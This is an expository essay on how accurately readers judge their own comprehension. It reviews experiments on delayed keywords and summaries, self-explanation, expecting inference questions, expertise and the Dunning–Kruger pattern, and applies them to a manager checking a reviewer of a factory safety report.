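Two experiments suggest that a reviewer would not get the same benefit just by waiting a day before saying how well she understood the report. In the 2003 experiment, the group without keywords also waited until they had read all six texts before rating any of them, and their gamma was only 0.27. Students in the Chicago experiment with biology excerpts likewise judged no better when they waited until they had read all six.

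Waiting may even make judgements worse. Xu and colleagues had first-year students of English at a Chinese university judge their comprehension of Chinese and English texts, either immediately or after an interval, and the immediate judgements were more accurate. This doesn't conflict with the keyword experiments, because Xu and colleagues tested the timing of the judgements, not the effect of writing a summary first. A reader who merely waits may forget some of what she knew about her understanding and learn nothing new about it.

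### Children, and attempts to repeat the result

Younger readers benefit less. De Bruin, Thiede and colleagues (2011) found that writing keywords after a delay improved the judgements of sixth and seventh graders but not fourth graders (*Generating keywords improves metacomprehension and self-regulation in elementary and middle school children*). Gamma was about 0.4 for the sixth graders who wrote keywords, compared with 0.70 for adults.

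Engelen and colleagues then used the same texts and tests with 255 Dutch sixth-graders and found no benefit. Gamma averaged 0.09 for children who wrote delayed keywords, 0.05 for those who wrote delayed summaries and 0.17 for those who wrote neither, differences that could easily have arisen by chance. The researchers note that their pupils read on a screen instead of on paper and may have had shorter delays. The tests were also noisy and asked mainly about facts, so they were not well suited to detecting a benefit that depends on the situation model.

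Much of the evidence for the keyword effect comes from Thiede and his collaborators. FORRT's *Understanding the Delayed-Keyword Effect on Metacomprehension Accuracy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one replication of the 2005 experiments, from 2020, and classes it as successful. In that replication, delayed keywords again improved relative accuracy but did not reduce bias. The reduction in overestimation among the 213 undergraduates doesn't contradict this, because that experiment compared delayed keywords with immediate ones and had no group without keywords.

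So delayed keywords should help a reviewer decide which sections to reread, but not whether she has done enough.

### Diagrams and wrong answers

A diagram can directly test whether a reader remembers how the parts of a text connect. In diagram experiments, students read about a chain of causes and effects and later write the steps in a row of empty boxes. Noushad and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which students who did this after a delay had average gammas of 0.56 and 0.43.

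In one study, 31 optometry students in Oman read six short texts, took a break of five to seven minutes and completed a diagram for each text. They then predicted their test scores, thinking aloud as they worked. The correlation (gamma) between their predictions and their actual scores was only 0.23. The study had no control group, so we can't tell whether the diagrams helped, but the recordings show how the diagrams could mislead students.

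Students usually lowered their predictions when they left a box empty, but when they filled it with something wrong, they often took the full diagram as proof that they had understood. One student filled every box incorrectly, predicted a score of 100% and got zero. The third of students whose predictions were furthest from their scores wrote an average of 0.52 answers per diagram that did not come from the text, compared with 0.14 for the most accurate third, though both groups left about the same number of boxes empty. Part of this difference is to be expected, because students who misremember a text will score badly and so have more room to overestimate.

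Students also kept using surface cues. One lowered her prediction because the diagram had taken her a long time and the text had a lot of information. Another understood a text about light-sensitive lenses and filled in the diagram perfectly. She predicted a score of 80% because the topic was new to her, but she scored 100%.

The same problem could affect summaries. If the reviewer remembers that the inspectors chose the 12 plants at random, she will write her summary easily and it will sound convincing, and she will probably be more confident than if she remembered nothing about how they chose them.

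### Whether a supervisor can judge from the summary

Someone commissioning a review might ask for the reviewer's summaries as evidence of what she understood. Engelen and colleagues tested a similar approach in Dutch schools. Fourteen teachers, who had been asked to read the texts and questions, estimated how many of the five questions on each text each of their pupils had answered correctly. They could see any keywords or summary the pupil had written.

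The teachers could not tell which texts a pupil had understood best (average gamma −0.02), and seeing keywords or summaries made no significant difference. But they judged which pupils did better overall nearly as well as teachers in earlier research had. Similarly, knowing that a reviewer is generally capable may not help much in working out which section of a report she has misunderstood.

In a second experiment, 15 teachers judged the work of 20 pupils without knowing their names, so they couldn't rely on existing opinions of the pupils. Gamma was 0.23 when the teachers saw keywords and −0.10 when they saw summaries. The teachers also underestimated the pupils. From the summaries, they expected an average of 1.8 correct answers out of five, but the pupils averaged 2.9. The test was multiple-choice, so the pupils may have recognized answers they could not have written down.

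The pupils' writing was itself poor evidence of how well they had understood the texts. The number of main ideas among a pupil's keywords for a text was only weakly related to the pupil's score on that text (gamma = 0.12, not significantly different from zero). The summaries averaged about 30 words, and two raters with written instructions agreed on how to classify only about two-thirds of the ideas in them. In the first experiment, the teachers also gave higher estimates when a list contained more incorrect keywords, so they may not have read the lists carefully.

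Engelen and colleagues suggest that writers may benefit from noticing how easily the words come, which nobody else can see. A reviewer might take ten seconds to produce keywords for one section and two minutes to produce equally good ones for another. She would have a reason to reread the second section, but her manager would see two similar lists.

Adults' summaries are probably more informative about comprehension than children's. Engelen and colleagues report that, in Thiede and Anderson's research, college students did better on the test when their summaries contained more ideas and overlapped more with a model summary. A manager could also compare a reviewer's summary with a model, but someone would first have to understand the report well enough to write that model. Asking the reviewer a few questions about the reasoning would often be simpler.

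### Using delayed summaries to review a long document

The factory reviewer should read the whole report, or at least several sections, before she writes anything. The experiments don't establish the shortest delay that works. In the 2003 keyword experiment, students read five more texts between reading the first text and writing about it, which probably took about half an hour. They wrote about the texts in the order they had read them, so they wrote five other lists of keywords between reading the last text and writing about it. The reviewer can also write about the sections in the order she read them, and take a break before she starts writing.

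Five keywords per section are probably enough for deciding what to reread. The gamma of 0.70 for keywords is at least as high as those for summaries, although it comes from a different experiment. A list of keywords can leave out how the ideas connect, so for the sections that support the main conclusions, she could write two or three sentences giving the conclusion and the reasons for it, though this combination of keywords and short summaries is untested.

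The reader should keep the report closed while she writes her summaries and rates her understanding of each section. With it open, she could copy good keywords from a section she hadn't understood. Afterwards, she should open the report and compare her summaries with the text, since she may not notice on her own that she has misremembered something. If she corrects a summary, she should lower her rating for that section and reread it.

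If her manager wants to see the summaries, she should hand over the originals with the corrections marked. A polished version written with the report open would show that she can find the main points, but not what she had understood before she reopened it.

A summary that accurately reflects the report is weak evidence that the report is correct, because it may repeat the report's mistakes. The experiments on delayed writing tested whether readers knew which texts they had understood, and the texts contained no planted errors for them to find.

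A summary written from memory may also leave out details that would reveal an error. The reviewer may well forget two conflicting figures within an hour, so she has to check the figures with the report open.

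## Having the reader explain the text or expect a test

While a reader is still working through a text, self-explanation can show her what she has failed to understand. She stops after each paragraph and states how it follows from what came before or connects with the rest of the text. A delayed summary can also show her this, but only after she has finished reading.

Suppose a text on ice ages contains this paragraph: "Ice sheets grow when summers are cool. Snow falls on these northern lands every winter, and it reflects most of the sunlight that reaches it." Both sentences are easy to read, but a reader who tries to explain them will ask why cool summers matter more than cold winters, which the paragraph doesn't say. She might work out that snow falls every winter anyway, so ice builds up only if the summer is too cool to melt it, and that the surviving snow reflects sunlight and keeps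 the ground colder. If she can't, she has found a gap in her situation model.

In Griffin and colleagues' version, students asked themselves what each paragraph added, how it related to earlier paragraphs and whether it raised new questions. They also saw a sample paragraph with remarks a reader might make to himself.

### Rereading and explaining

Griffin, Wiley and Thiede (2008), in *Individual Differences, Rereading, and Self-Explanation*, compared explaining a text with simply rereading it. In their first experiment, 36 students read each text once and another 36 read each twice. The average correlation between students' predictions and their scores was 0.22 after one reading and 0.46 after two.

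Rereading mainly helped students who had poor reading skills or a low working-memory capacity, meaning that they could keep relatively little information in mind while using it. These students judged their comprehension less accurately than the others after one reading, but just as accurately after two. According to the researchers, following the text takes all of these students' attention the first time, but the second time they have some left to notice how well they are following it.

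In the second experiment, rereading produced a smaller improvement, from 0.21 to 0.39, which was not statistically significant. Students who explained the text to themselves as they reread it judged their comprehension more accurately than students who only reread it. This was true regardless of their reading skill or working memory, so explaining seems to do more than give struggling readers another chance to understand the text.

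Other studies of rereading have had mixed results. In two experiments in *The Rereading Effect* (Rawson, Dunlosky and Thiede, 2000), a second reading raised gamma from 0.24 to 0.57 and from 0.19 to 0.55. But Chiang, Therriault and Franks (2010) found no difference, and Margolin and Snyder (2018) found slightly lower accuracy after two readings than after one. A skilled reviewer would probably gain less from rereading than the students it helped most.

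Self-explanation is not dependable either. In an experiment by Griffin and colleagues (2019), students who explained the texts had an average gamma of 0.46, compared with 0.08 for students who only read them. Jaeger and Wiley (2014) found the opposite, with −0.05 for students who explained and 0.18 for students who did not. Their groups had only 23 and 24 students, so the result may be due to chance. Reading and explaining at the same time may also have overloaded the students, but this doesn't obviously account for the difference, because students in the 2019 experiment also read each text only once, and the two experiments used similar students and materials. It would still be sensible for a reviewer to read a difficult section once and explain it on the second reading, as students did in 2008.

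There is some evidence that explaining improves understanding as well as judgement. Griffin and colleagues describe research in which students worked one at a time and answered prompts to explain as they read. These students did substantially better on inference questions but not on memory questions. But in the 2019 experiment, where students received instructions and then explained silently on their own, explaining had no significant effect on scores.

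Explaining a text has a risk for a reviewer that it doesn't have for a student. A student who sees no connection between two statements in a textbook should usually try to supply one, because the textbook is probably right. A reviewer who does the same may repair a fault in the report without noticing. She might assume that 12 volunteers are enough because all the company's plants follow the same rules, a claim that isn't in the report. She could guard against this by marking every connection she supplied, though none of these experiments tested that precaution.

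### Expecting questions about the reasoning

Telling readers what kind of understanding counts can also help them judge their comprehension better, without any extra task. Griffin and colleagues tested this in four experiments. In the first, they divided 120 undergraduates into three groups. One group expected questions on specific details and practised on such questions. Another expected questions on the connections between different parts of a text and practised on inference questions. The third knew only that there would be a test. The practice questions were about other texts, so they gave no feedback on the six texts used in the final tests. Everyone then took both kinds of test on those six.

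Students who expected inference questions predicted their inference scores more accurately than their memory scores. Students who expected memory questions predicted their memory scores more accurately, as did those who knew only that there would be a test, though for them the difference was smaller. On the inference tests, gamma averaged 0.53 for students who expected inference questions and 0.16 for those who knew only that there would be a test. Students apparently judge how much of the text they will remember unless someone specifies what understanding means.

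The improvement came with somewhat worse predictions of memory scores. That would matter little to the factory reviewer, who can look up details in the report.

In the second experiment, 80 students received either a description of the coming test or sample questions, but not both. Only the description changed their judgements. Students who had practised on inference questions still predicted their memory scores better than their inference scores. The researchers suggest that these students mistook the inference questions for difficult memory questions. Each group had only 20 students, so the result is better evidence of which kind of preparation matters than of how much it helps.

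In the third experiment, the researchers waited until 72 students had read all six texts before telling them what to expect. Gamma on the inference tests was 0.46 for those who now expected inference questions and 0.08 for those who had no expectation. Because the students had already finished reading, the instruction must have changed which cues they used to make their estimates, not how they read.

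The fourth experiment, with 160 students, combined expecting a test with self-explanation. Expecting a test alone raised gamma from 0.08 to 0.51, and explaining alone raised it to 0.46. Students who did both were about half a standard deviation more accurate than students who did only one. The researchers conclude that the two work separately, since readers get new cues from explaining and learn which cues to use from expecting the test. The data are consistent with this but also with some overlap, because expecting a test improved accuracy by 0.79 standard deviations among students who only read and by 0.52 among those who also explained.

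These are large effects for a few words of instruction, but there are two reasons to expect smaller ones elsewhere. All four experiments came from the same researchers and used the same texts. The students given no expectation about the test also judged their own comprehension unusually poorly, which left more room for improvement. Their gammas were between 0.08 and 0.16, compared with an average of 0.24 across studies of unaided readers. The instruction did not reliably raise test scores, so a reader who expects inference questions may know better which sections she has misunderstood without having understood more of them.

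The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from *Improving Metacomprehension Accuracy in an Undergraduate Course Context* (Wiley, Griffin and colleagues, 2016), which combined the two methods. Some students on a research methods course received the self-explanation instructions and were also led to expect inference questions. According to Griffin and colleagues' summary, these students judged their understanding of the assigned readings more accurately, restudied more effectively and scored higher on the course quizzes. The readings all belonged to one course, so they were more like the sections of a report than the unrelated texts used in most experiments. The study doesn't show how much each method contributed.

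### The illusion of explanatory depth

Explaining something can also make people less confident that they understand it. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as zippers, flush toilets and cylinder locks. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, and fell further after a question that required knowledge of the mechanism. Rozenblit and Keil call the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

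When other people did similar tasks involving capital cities, familiar procedures such as baking, or the plots of films, their ratings fell much less or not at all. This suggests that the participants had not simply become more modest about everything. People can check whether they know the capital of Peru by trying to recall it, but when they check whether they understand a zipper, they may picture one closing and mistake knowing what it does for knowing how it works.

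A reviewer could make the same mistake with a summary diagram of a factory's safety system or with the phrase "a representative sample of plants". If she had never thought about how the inspectors chose the sample, asking her to explain it in writing would probably lower her confidence.

People lowered their ratings after trying to explain, which shows that they had claimed more understanding than they were then prepared to defend. The lower ratings may still not predict later performance. If the reviewer lowers her estimate for every section by the same amount, she will rank the sections no better than before and may now be underconfident. Rozenblit and Keil also asked about familiar objects, not texts that people had just read, so their results can't replace the experiments on self-explanation.

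Receiving an explanation, unlike producing one, can make people more overconfident. In *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2023) showed people with little knowledge of physics either a correct video about force or one that relied on common misconceptions. Those who watched the misleading video learned more of the misconceptions and less of the physics, yet they were more inclined to believe they had understood the topic and needed no further teaching. Misconceptions about force often match what people already think, so an explanation based on them gives people little reason to doubt their understanding.

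### Learning with an AI assistant

Chatbots built on large language models can supply a finished explanation of almost anything. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) tested whether a chatbot that demanded more of its users would give them a better idea of what they had learned. They first interviewed 16 students. Some wanted something like a conversation with a more knowledgeable version of themselves, or said a wrong answer would make them stop and think.

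The researchers then built three alternatives to an ordinary chatbot. One used what they call future-self explanations, another presented contrasting answers, and the third gave guided hints. They compared the four chatbots among 85 participants at European universities, each of whom used one. The participants had to understand an academic concept sufficiently and solve a logic puzzle.

People who used the ordinary chatbot thought they had understood a lot but learned the least. Future-self explanations brought perceived and actual understanding closest together but increased mental workload. Guided hints produced the largest learning gains, without a proportional increase in frustration.

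So the version that taught people the most was not the one that gave them the most accurate view of what they had learned. A person can learn a lot and still overestimate how much, or learn little and know it. The study is suggestive at best about which version to choose, since Eleftheriou and colleagues describe it as exploratory and divided 85 people among four versions, about 21 each. It was also about learning, and none of the participants had to find errors in what the chatbot wrote.

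### Comparing the remedies

A 2020 meta-analysis pooled 28 comparisons (2,236 participants) between students who used one of seven remedies and students who used none. Every study tested comprehension with questions that required students to infer or apply what they had read. The average correlation between students' judgements and their scores was 0.14 without a remedy and 0.41 with one. The average improvement was 0.46 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.60), so about two-thirds of the students with a remedy judged more accurately than the average student without one.

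The table gives the result for each remedy and a rough estimate of the time it would add to reviewing a forty-page report with ten sections. The estimates assume two minutes to read a page, one minute to explain it, and two minutes per section for keywords or five for a summary.

| Remedy | Comparisons | Improvement in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) | Addition to the review |
|---|---|---|---|
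| Expecting inference questions | 3 | 0.84 (0.40 to 1.27) | A sentence of instruction, or about 15 minutes with practice questions |
| Completing diagrams after a delay | 2 | 0.72 (0.22 to 1.21) | Brief training, and somebody to prepare the diagrams |
| Writing summaries after a delay | 6 | 0.49 (0.22 to 0.77) | 50 minutes |
| Drawing maps of how the ideas connect | 2 | 0.47 (−0.08 to 1.03) | Extensive training, then time to draw |
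| Writing keywords after a delay | 7 | 0.34 (0.08 to 0.61) | 20 minutes |
| Self-explanation | 2 | 0.34 (−0.20 to 0.89) | 40 minutes |
| Rereading | 6 | 0.32 (0.02 to 0.61) | Up to 80 minutes |

The order in the table is not reliable. Expecting inference questions did better than keywords and rereading, and each difference would be significant on its own (p = 0.03 for both). But seven remedies make 21 comparisons, and about one of those would be significant by chance even if all the remedies were equally good. No difference was significant after a correction for this. The result for expecting inference questions also comes entirely from the three experiments by Griffin and colleagues, whereas the average for keywords includes several groups of schoolchildren. Across the three kinds of delayed task, university students improved by 0.62 standard deviations and schoolchildren by 0.31, so a professional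 reviewer might gain more from keywords than the table suggests.

The overall average is more reliable, although it probably overstates the benefit of the remedies a little. The smaller studies included fewer disappointing results than one would expect if researchers published everything, but adjusting for this lowers the average improvement only to 0.41. About 65% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies, so the gain is likely to differ from one setting to another.

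In *Mind the Gap Between Comprehension and Metacomprehension*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) combined 502 effects from 115 studies with 15,889 participants, according to BNU (2022), the Beijing university where several of them work. The average correlation without a remedy was 0.178. They found that many remedies worked, including delayed summaries and delayed keywords, and that the benefits of different remedies tended to add up. This agrees with the experiment that combined self-explanation with the expectation of inference questions, and it supports combining easy remedies more strongly than searching for the single best one.

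Although the remedies improved readers' judgement, in the 2020 analysis they together raised comprehension test scores by only 0.13 standard deviations. Drawing maps helped most, while delayed summaries and keywords did not help at all. Researchers have seldom measured how these remedies affect overconfidence, so the pooled results don't help with deciding when to stop.

### What the gain is worth

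If we treat the average correlations of 0.14 and 0.41 as gammas, a reader puts 57% of the untied pairs of texts in the right order at the lower correlation and about 70% at the higher one. A reviewer comparing ten sections would then get about 26 of the 45 pairs right at the lower correlation and about 32 at the higher one.

Suppose she has time to reread five of the ten sections and picks the five she rates lowest. If her ratings and scores follow bell curves, she will pick on average about 3.5 of the five sections she understood least with the remedy, 2.9 without it, and 2.5 if she chooses at random. The remedy would therefore lead her to about two more badly understood sections for every three reports. She would hardly notice the difference in a single review, but an organization that commissions hundreds of reviews might.

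Twenty minutes of writing keywords is worthwhile if she then has time to reread only half of the report. If she has time to reread all of it carefully, she needs a ranking much less, because she will return to the sections she misunderstood anyway.

Telling a reader to expect inference questions is worth trying in any case, because it takes almost no time. Before the factory reviewer starts, her manager could tell her that he will ask how the conclusions follow from the evidence, not what the figures were. If he forgets, he can still tell her before she rates the sections. She could explain to herself only the sections that support the main conclusions, such as the ones on pages 12 and 31, and do this on a second reading. Rereading and explaining those two sections would take about 25 minutes.

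The manager should then ask at least some of the questions, because a reviewer who learns that the manager never asks them will probably stop preparing for them.

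## Choosing the reader: whether expertise helps

The remedies so far are meant to help the reviewer better judge what she has understood. The manager who commissions the review of the factory report could instead choose a better reader, most obviously someone who knows the field.

An expert will probably understand more of the report than a newcomer, but that doesn't mean she will know which sections she has misunderstood or have the right level of confidence overall.

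### Physics and music students

The belief that experts judge their own comprehension poorly comes largely from Glenberg and Epstein's *Inexpert calibration of comprehension* (1987). In their earlier experiments, readers' confidence had not predicted their scores. This puzzled Glenberg and Epstein, who felt they could usually tell when they had understood something. But most of the reading they had in mind was in their own field, so they wondered whether readers judge well only where they are experts.

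They recruited 70 people at the University of Wisconsin who had taken at least two university courses in physics or music theory. Each person read 32 one-paragraph texts over two days, 16 a day, half on physics and half on music. At the end of each day, participants rated from 1 to 6 how confident they were that they could judge an inference from each text's central principle. They then judged one such inference true or false. For example, one music text described the theory that every part of a good composition is essential, as the parts of a body are. Participants had to judge the inference that, according to this theory, deleting specific parts cannot improve some compositions.

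Each additional physics course was associated with comprehension scores about 3 percentage points higher on the physics texts, and each additional music course with scores about 1 point higher on the music texts. Students were also more confident about texts in the field they had studied.

But the students could hardly tell which texts within a field they had understood. Average gamma was 0.06 for the music texts and 0.02 for the physics texts, and in physics it was lower for students with more training. For students with an average number of music courses, the researchers' equation predicts a gamma of 0.32 with no physics courses and 0.02 with the average number (between two and three). Music courses had no comparable effect on gamma for the music texts. Gamma calculated across both fields together was 0.18 on the first day and 0.30 on the second.

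Glenberg and Epstein suggest that this happened because students judged how well they would do by their standing in the field. Someone who thinks of himself as a physics student expects to do better on physics texts than on music texts, but that helps him only when he compares a physics text with a music text.

To test the explanation, the researchers replaced each student's 32 ratings with two numbers, one for all the music texts and one for all the physics texts, both calculated from the courses the student had taken. These numbers gave an average gamma of 0.22, compared with 0.20 for the students' own ratings. Somebody who had seen only a list of a student's courses could therefore have predicted his results as well as he did after reading the texts.

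The students' ratings varied within each field, mostly with how familiar they found the topics, but this variation didn't improve their predictions. The experiment may also have encouraged them to base their ratings on their standing in each field. They knew the researchers had selected them because of their courses, and the physics and music texts alternated. A reviewer is in a similar position when her manager tells her he chose her as the expert on factories.

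After answering a question, the students judged their answers fairly well, with gammas of 0.42 for music and 0.36 for physics, and training made no detectable difference. But answering one question didn't help them predict whether they would correctly answer a second question on the same text.

### Readers who know baseball

Jee, Wiley and Griffin (2006) report in *Expertise and the Illusion of Comprehension* that the 1987 result had been cited more than 100 times for the claim that expertise harms self-judgement, although they knew of no replication.

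Their main objection is that the original analysis did not test whether the effect of physics courses on relative accuracy for physics texts differed from zero. It showed that physics courses affected relative accuracy differently for physics texts than for music texts, but two effects can differ significantly from each other when neither differs significantly from zero. They also object that the music courses showed no such pattern and that each text had only one true-or-false question.

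They are right that the test was missing, but the original result would probably have passed it. A rough calculation from the published averages, standard deviations and correlations gives a p value of about 0.004 for the effect of physics courses on the physics texts. Guessing doesn't easily explain the effect. Students who know little guess more, and lucky guesses make them look like worse judges, so guessing should have made the students with more training look like better judges.

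A better reason for caution is that few students had taken many physics courses. For a student with 11 courses, the most in the sample, the equation predicts a gamma of about −0.97, meaning the student would rank almost every pair of texts backwards. That is hard to believe, so the relationship can't be a straight line over the whole range, and a few unusual students could have heavily influenced the equation.

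Jee and colleagues chose baseball for their experiment because knowledge of the game has no obvious connection with intelligence or reading ability. They gave 98 Chicago undergraduates five texts about baseball, on topics such as curve balls and bunting strategy, and five about other subjects. Each text had about 400 words and five short-answer questions, and the students predicted how many they would answer correctly. At the end, they took a 45-question test of baseball knowledge.

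Knowledge of baseball correlated at 0.61 with scores on the baseball texts and at 0.54 with predicted scores. Its correlation with relative accuracy, −0.08, was not statistically significant. The table uses the published statistics to estimate typical results for a reader who knew little about baseball and one who knew a lot.

| Baseball texts | Reader with 5 of 45 on the knowledge test | Reader with 35 of 45 |
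|---|---|---|
| Predicted score (of 5) | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Actual score (of 5) | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Bias | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Relative accuracy (Pearson's correlation) | 0.21 | 0.12 |

The knowledgeable reader understands much more than the other. Both are underconfident, unlike most readers in this research, but she is less so, and her predictions tend to be closer to her scores on individual texts. She seems slightly worse at ranking the texts, though this may well be chance. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for her relative accuracy minus the other reader's runs from −0.35 to 0.16. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that knowledge harms relative accuracy, but it can't rule out a moderate harm. Only 17 of the 98 students scored above 30 on the knowledge test.

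Griffin, Jee and Wiley again found in *The Effects of Domain Knowledge on Metacomprehension Accuracy* (2009) that baseball knowledge was unrelated to relative accuracy and that readers who knew more were less underconfident. They also tested a group who answered the questions without reading the texts. They concluded from this comparison, and from readers' ratings of topic familiarity, that knowledgeable readers were no more likely than others to ignore the particular text and judge by familiarity with the subject. But these readers made better use of that familiarity when predicting how well they would do overall.

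This conclusion conflicts with the 1987 explanation, possibly because the experiments differed. The baseball readers came from a general pool of psychology students and read the texts on each subject in a separate block, so they had less reason to think of themselves as experts or non-experts.

### Good learners who doubt themselves

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors*, asked whether, in memory tasks, people who learn more also know better what they have learned. They pooled 43 results from 13 studies with 2,406 participants. Participants studied words, word pairs or pictures, predicted how likely they were to remember each item, and then took a recall test. Those who recalled more had slightly lower relative accuracy, meaning that their predictions were slightly worse at distinguishing the items they would recall from those they would forget (correlation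 −0.10, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to −0.05).

Two new experiments found stronger relationships. In one, 102 young adults studied the details of 30 paintings, and their memory for those details measured how well they learned. In a separate task, they learned the Chinese translations of 20 Swahili words and predicted which ones they would remember. People who remembered more about the paintings had lower relative accuracy for the words (r = −0.23). Because the two measures came from different tasks, using the same recall scores twice can't explain this result. In the other experiment, with 481 people and 30 Swahili words, both measures came from a single task and the correlation was −0.27.

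These differences are still small. If learning and relative accuracy both follow bell curves, the better learner of two people chosen at random would be the worse judge between 53% and 59% of the time.

Hu and colleagues attribute the result to underconfidence. Good learners remembered many of the items they had expected to forget. In an invented example, two people each study 20 words and expect to remember ten.

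| | Weak learner | Strong learner |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled, of the ten words she expected to remember | 5 | 8 |
| Recalled, of the ten words she expected to forget | 1 | 5 |
| Total recalled | 6 | 13 |
| Bias | +20 points | −15 points |
| Gamma | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The strong learner has the lower gamma because she remembered five words she had expected to forget. This is partly arithmetic, since such errors lower gamma by definition. The underconfidence explanation therefore identifies which predictions were wrong, but not why good learners made them. Hu and colleagues suggest that good learners may put so much attention into learning that they have less left for judging it.

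Gamma is misleading for someone who needs to rely on a reader's word. When the strong learner said she would remember a word, she was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the weak learner. In the experiment with 481 people, better learners also recalled more of the words they had rated highest. A sign-off is a claim to have understood, so a manager should care more about how often such claims are right than about how often the reader doubts herself needlessly. Misplaced confidence can let a fault through, whereas needless doubt means spending some time rereading.

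### From remembered words to understood texts

There are several reasons not to assume that good readers have the same weakness. Hu and colleagues define expert learners as people who recall a lot, whatever they knew beforehand. Knowledge of a field is different, though there is some evidence that it has a similar effect. Hu and colleagues describe research by Witherby and colleagues (2023) in which people with more prior knowledge predicted their recall less accurately, again because they remembered items they had expected to forget.

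Judging memory also differs from judging comprehension. Griffin, Mielicki and Wiley (2019), in *Improving Students' Metacomprehension Accuracy*, argue that the two judgements are based on different cues and that the same intervention can affect them in opposite ways.

An expert can also easily fill in connections that a report never makes, because she knows the subject. This mistake hardly arises with word pairs. It would make her overconfident, whereas the good learners in the memory experiments were underconfident.

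The baseball results suggest the same thing. In those results, the readers who knew the most were the least underconfident, whereas in the Swahili experiments the people who recalled the most were the most underconfident.

### The Dunning–Kruger pattern

A better-known claim is that the least competent people overestimate themselves most. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Kruger and Dunning tested students on logic, grammar and humour and asked them how they compared with their peers. On average, those in the bottom quarter did better than about 12% of the group but thought they had done better than about 62%. Kruger and Dunning argued that people who lack a skill also lack what they need to recognize good performance. For example, someone who can't tell a valid argument from an invalid one can't judge their own answers on a logic test.

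Critics reply that the Dunning–Kruger pattern would appear even if poor performers were no worse than good ones at judging themselves. Suppose nobody in a group can judge their own performance, and everyone guesses the 62nd percentile. The bottom quarter, who average about the 12th percentile, would overestimate themselves by about 50 points, and the top quarter, who average about the 88th, would underestimate themselves by about 26.

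Real people have some insight, but their estimates and scores are only loosely related, so the estimates of people with extreme scores tend to lie closer to the average, an effect called regression to the mean. Luck adds to it, because some people in the bottom quarter were unlucky on that test and would do better on another. People also tend to think they are better than average, so the overestimates at the bottom will be larger than the underestimates at the top.

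The critics are probably right that regression produces much of the pattern, but a manager who relies on a weak reviewer's overestimate will be misled whatever the cause. Poor self-knowledge is also one possible explanation for the weak relationship between estimates and scores. Kruger and Dunning found that training in logic made poor performers assess themselves more accurately, which regression alone doesn't predict.

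Hu and colleagues show why the Dunning–Kruger pattern is a bad guide to who has more insight. In their experiment with 102 people, the quarter who recalled the fewest words overestimated their recall by 42 percentage points, while the top quarter underestimated theirs by 8. In the larger experiment, the figures were 32 and 13. Both experiments fit the pattern, yet in both the people who recalled less were better at telling which words they would remember. The invented example above shows how this can happen, since the weak learner has both the larger bias and the higher gamma.

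The baseball experiment avoids part of the statistical problem because it measured knowledge with a separate questionnaire. An unlucky score on the reading test therefore couldn't put anyone in the low-knowledge group. On average, readers in that group did not overestimate their comprehension, so people who know little about a subject aren't always overconfident about how well they understand texts on it.

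### What this means for choosing a reviewer

The manager should normally choose the person who knows more about the subject, even if she is no better at judging her own understanding. Suppose the factory report had ten sections with five questions each. If the two readers in the baseball table did as well on these questions as on the baseball texts, one would answer 39 of the 50 correctly and the other 27. Delayed keywords or self-explanation would not make up that difference, because they mainly help a reader choose what to reread. Real candidates will usually differ less than those two readers, and none of these experiments measured how many faults readers found.

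Selecting people for good self-judgement is much harder. In the 1987 study, students' gammas on the two days correlated at −0.03, so someone who judged well on the first day was no more likely to judge well on the second. Their test scores correlated at 0.37 between days and their confidence at 0.84, so confidence is the quality a manager will see most consistently. It was of some use for comparing people, since the more confident students scored higher on average, but Glenberg and Epstein put this down to students knowing how well they generally do on tests. A manager can learn how well a reviewer generally does from the reviewer's record.

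Her expertise also has to match the reasoning in the report. The fault in the factory report is in its sampling, and a safety engineer could know every machine in the 40 plants and still not ask how the inspectors chose 12 of those plants. She may feel equally sure of the whole report because it is about factories. The manager could show her the table of contents and ask which sections depend on knowledge outside her field, such as statistics or employment law. The results across physics and music suggest that she can answer this fairly well. He can then give those sections to someone else.

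When an expert reviews a report in her own field, her view of which sections she has understood deserves much less weight. One way to see what her ratings add is to have her rate each section from its title, then again after reading it. If the ratings hardly change, they probably reflect what she already knew about the subject. They may still be correct, but they are weak evidence of what she took from the report. Nobody seems to have tested this procedure with reviewers.

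An expert's confidence most needs an outside check when a mistake would be serious and she could not have found it from the work itself. Glenberg and Epstein describe a 1981 study by Bradley in which undergraduates ranked their knowledge of 12 subjects and then answered questions on them. They did better on the subjects they ranked higher, but were also more confident in their wrong answers on those subjects. A mistaken expert may therefore sound surer than a mistaken newcomer, and a colleague who defers to her will not catch the mistake.

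The manager should question the reviewer about the reasoning, as he would any other reviewer, and ask how sure she is of each answer. The physics and music students were far more accurate at judging answers they had already given than at predicting future ones, however much training they had. He should ask about every section that matters, because answering one question didn't help those students predict how they would do on the next.

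## Asking reviewers how much their checking has missed

When the manager asks the reviewer about the reasoning in the factory report, he tests whether she understood it. He doesn't test her other claim, that the report has no serious errors. He could ask her how much she thinks she missed, but she has less evidence for that estimate than for a judgment of her own understanding.

A reviewer who tries to explain a section and can't will notice, but nothing alerts her when she reads past an error. The students in the 1982 experiment, for example, missed contradictions and still said they had understood the text. A reviewer's list of corrections includes only the errors she found, so she can't use it to work out what share she caught.

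The most obvious cues left to a reviewer are how many errors she found and how hard she worked. Suppose she finds 12 errors in a report that contains 15, and 12 in another that contains 40. She has caught 80% of the errors in the first and 30% in the second, but she has 12 corrections for each and may have spent two days on both. A long list of corrections can mean that she checks well or that the report is bad.

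Software companies have the same problem when programmers inspect code for defects. *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections* (El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich, 1999) describes firms that compare the number of defects found with a historical norm, treating an unusually high number as a sign of bad code and an unusually low one as a sign of a careless inspection. This works only if inspection quality varies more than code quality. Another rule of thumb is that each page still contains about as many defects as the inspectors found on it, but El Emam and colleagues know of no systematic evidence for this.

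They also warn that false alarms may make inspectors too confident. A reviewer who wrongly marks ten sound passages as faulty has a longer list of corrections and may think she has been especially thorough.

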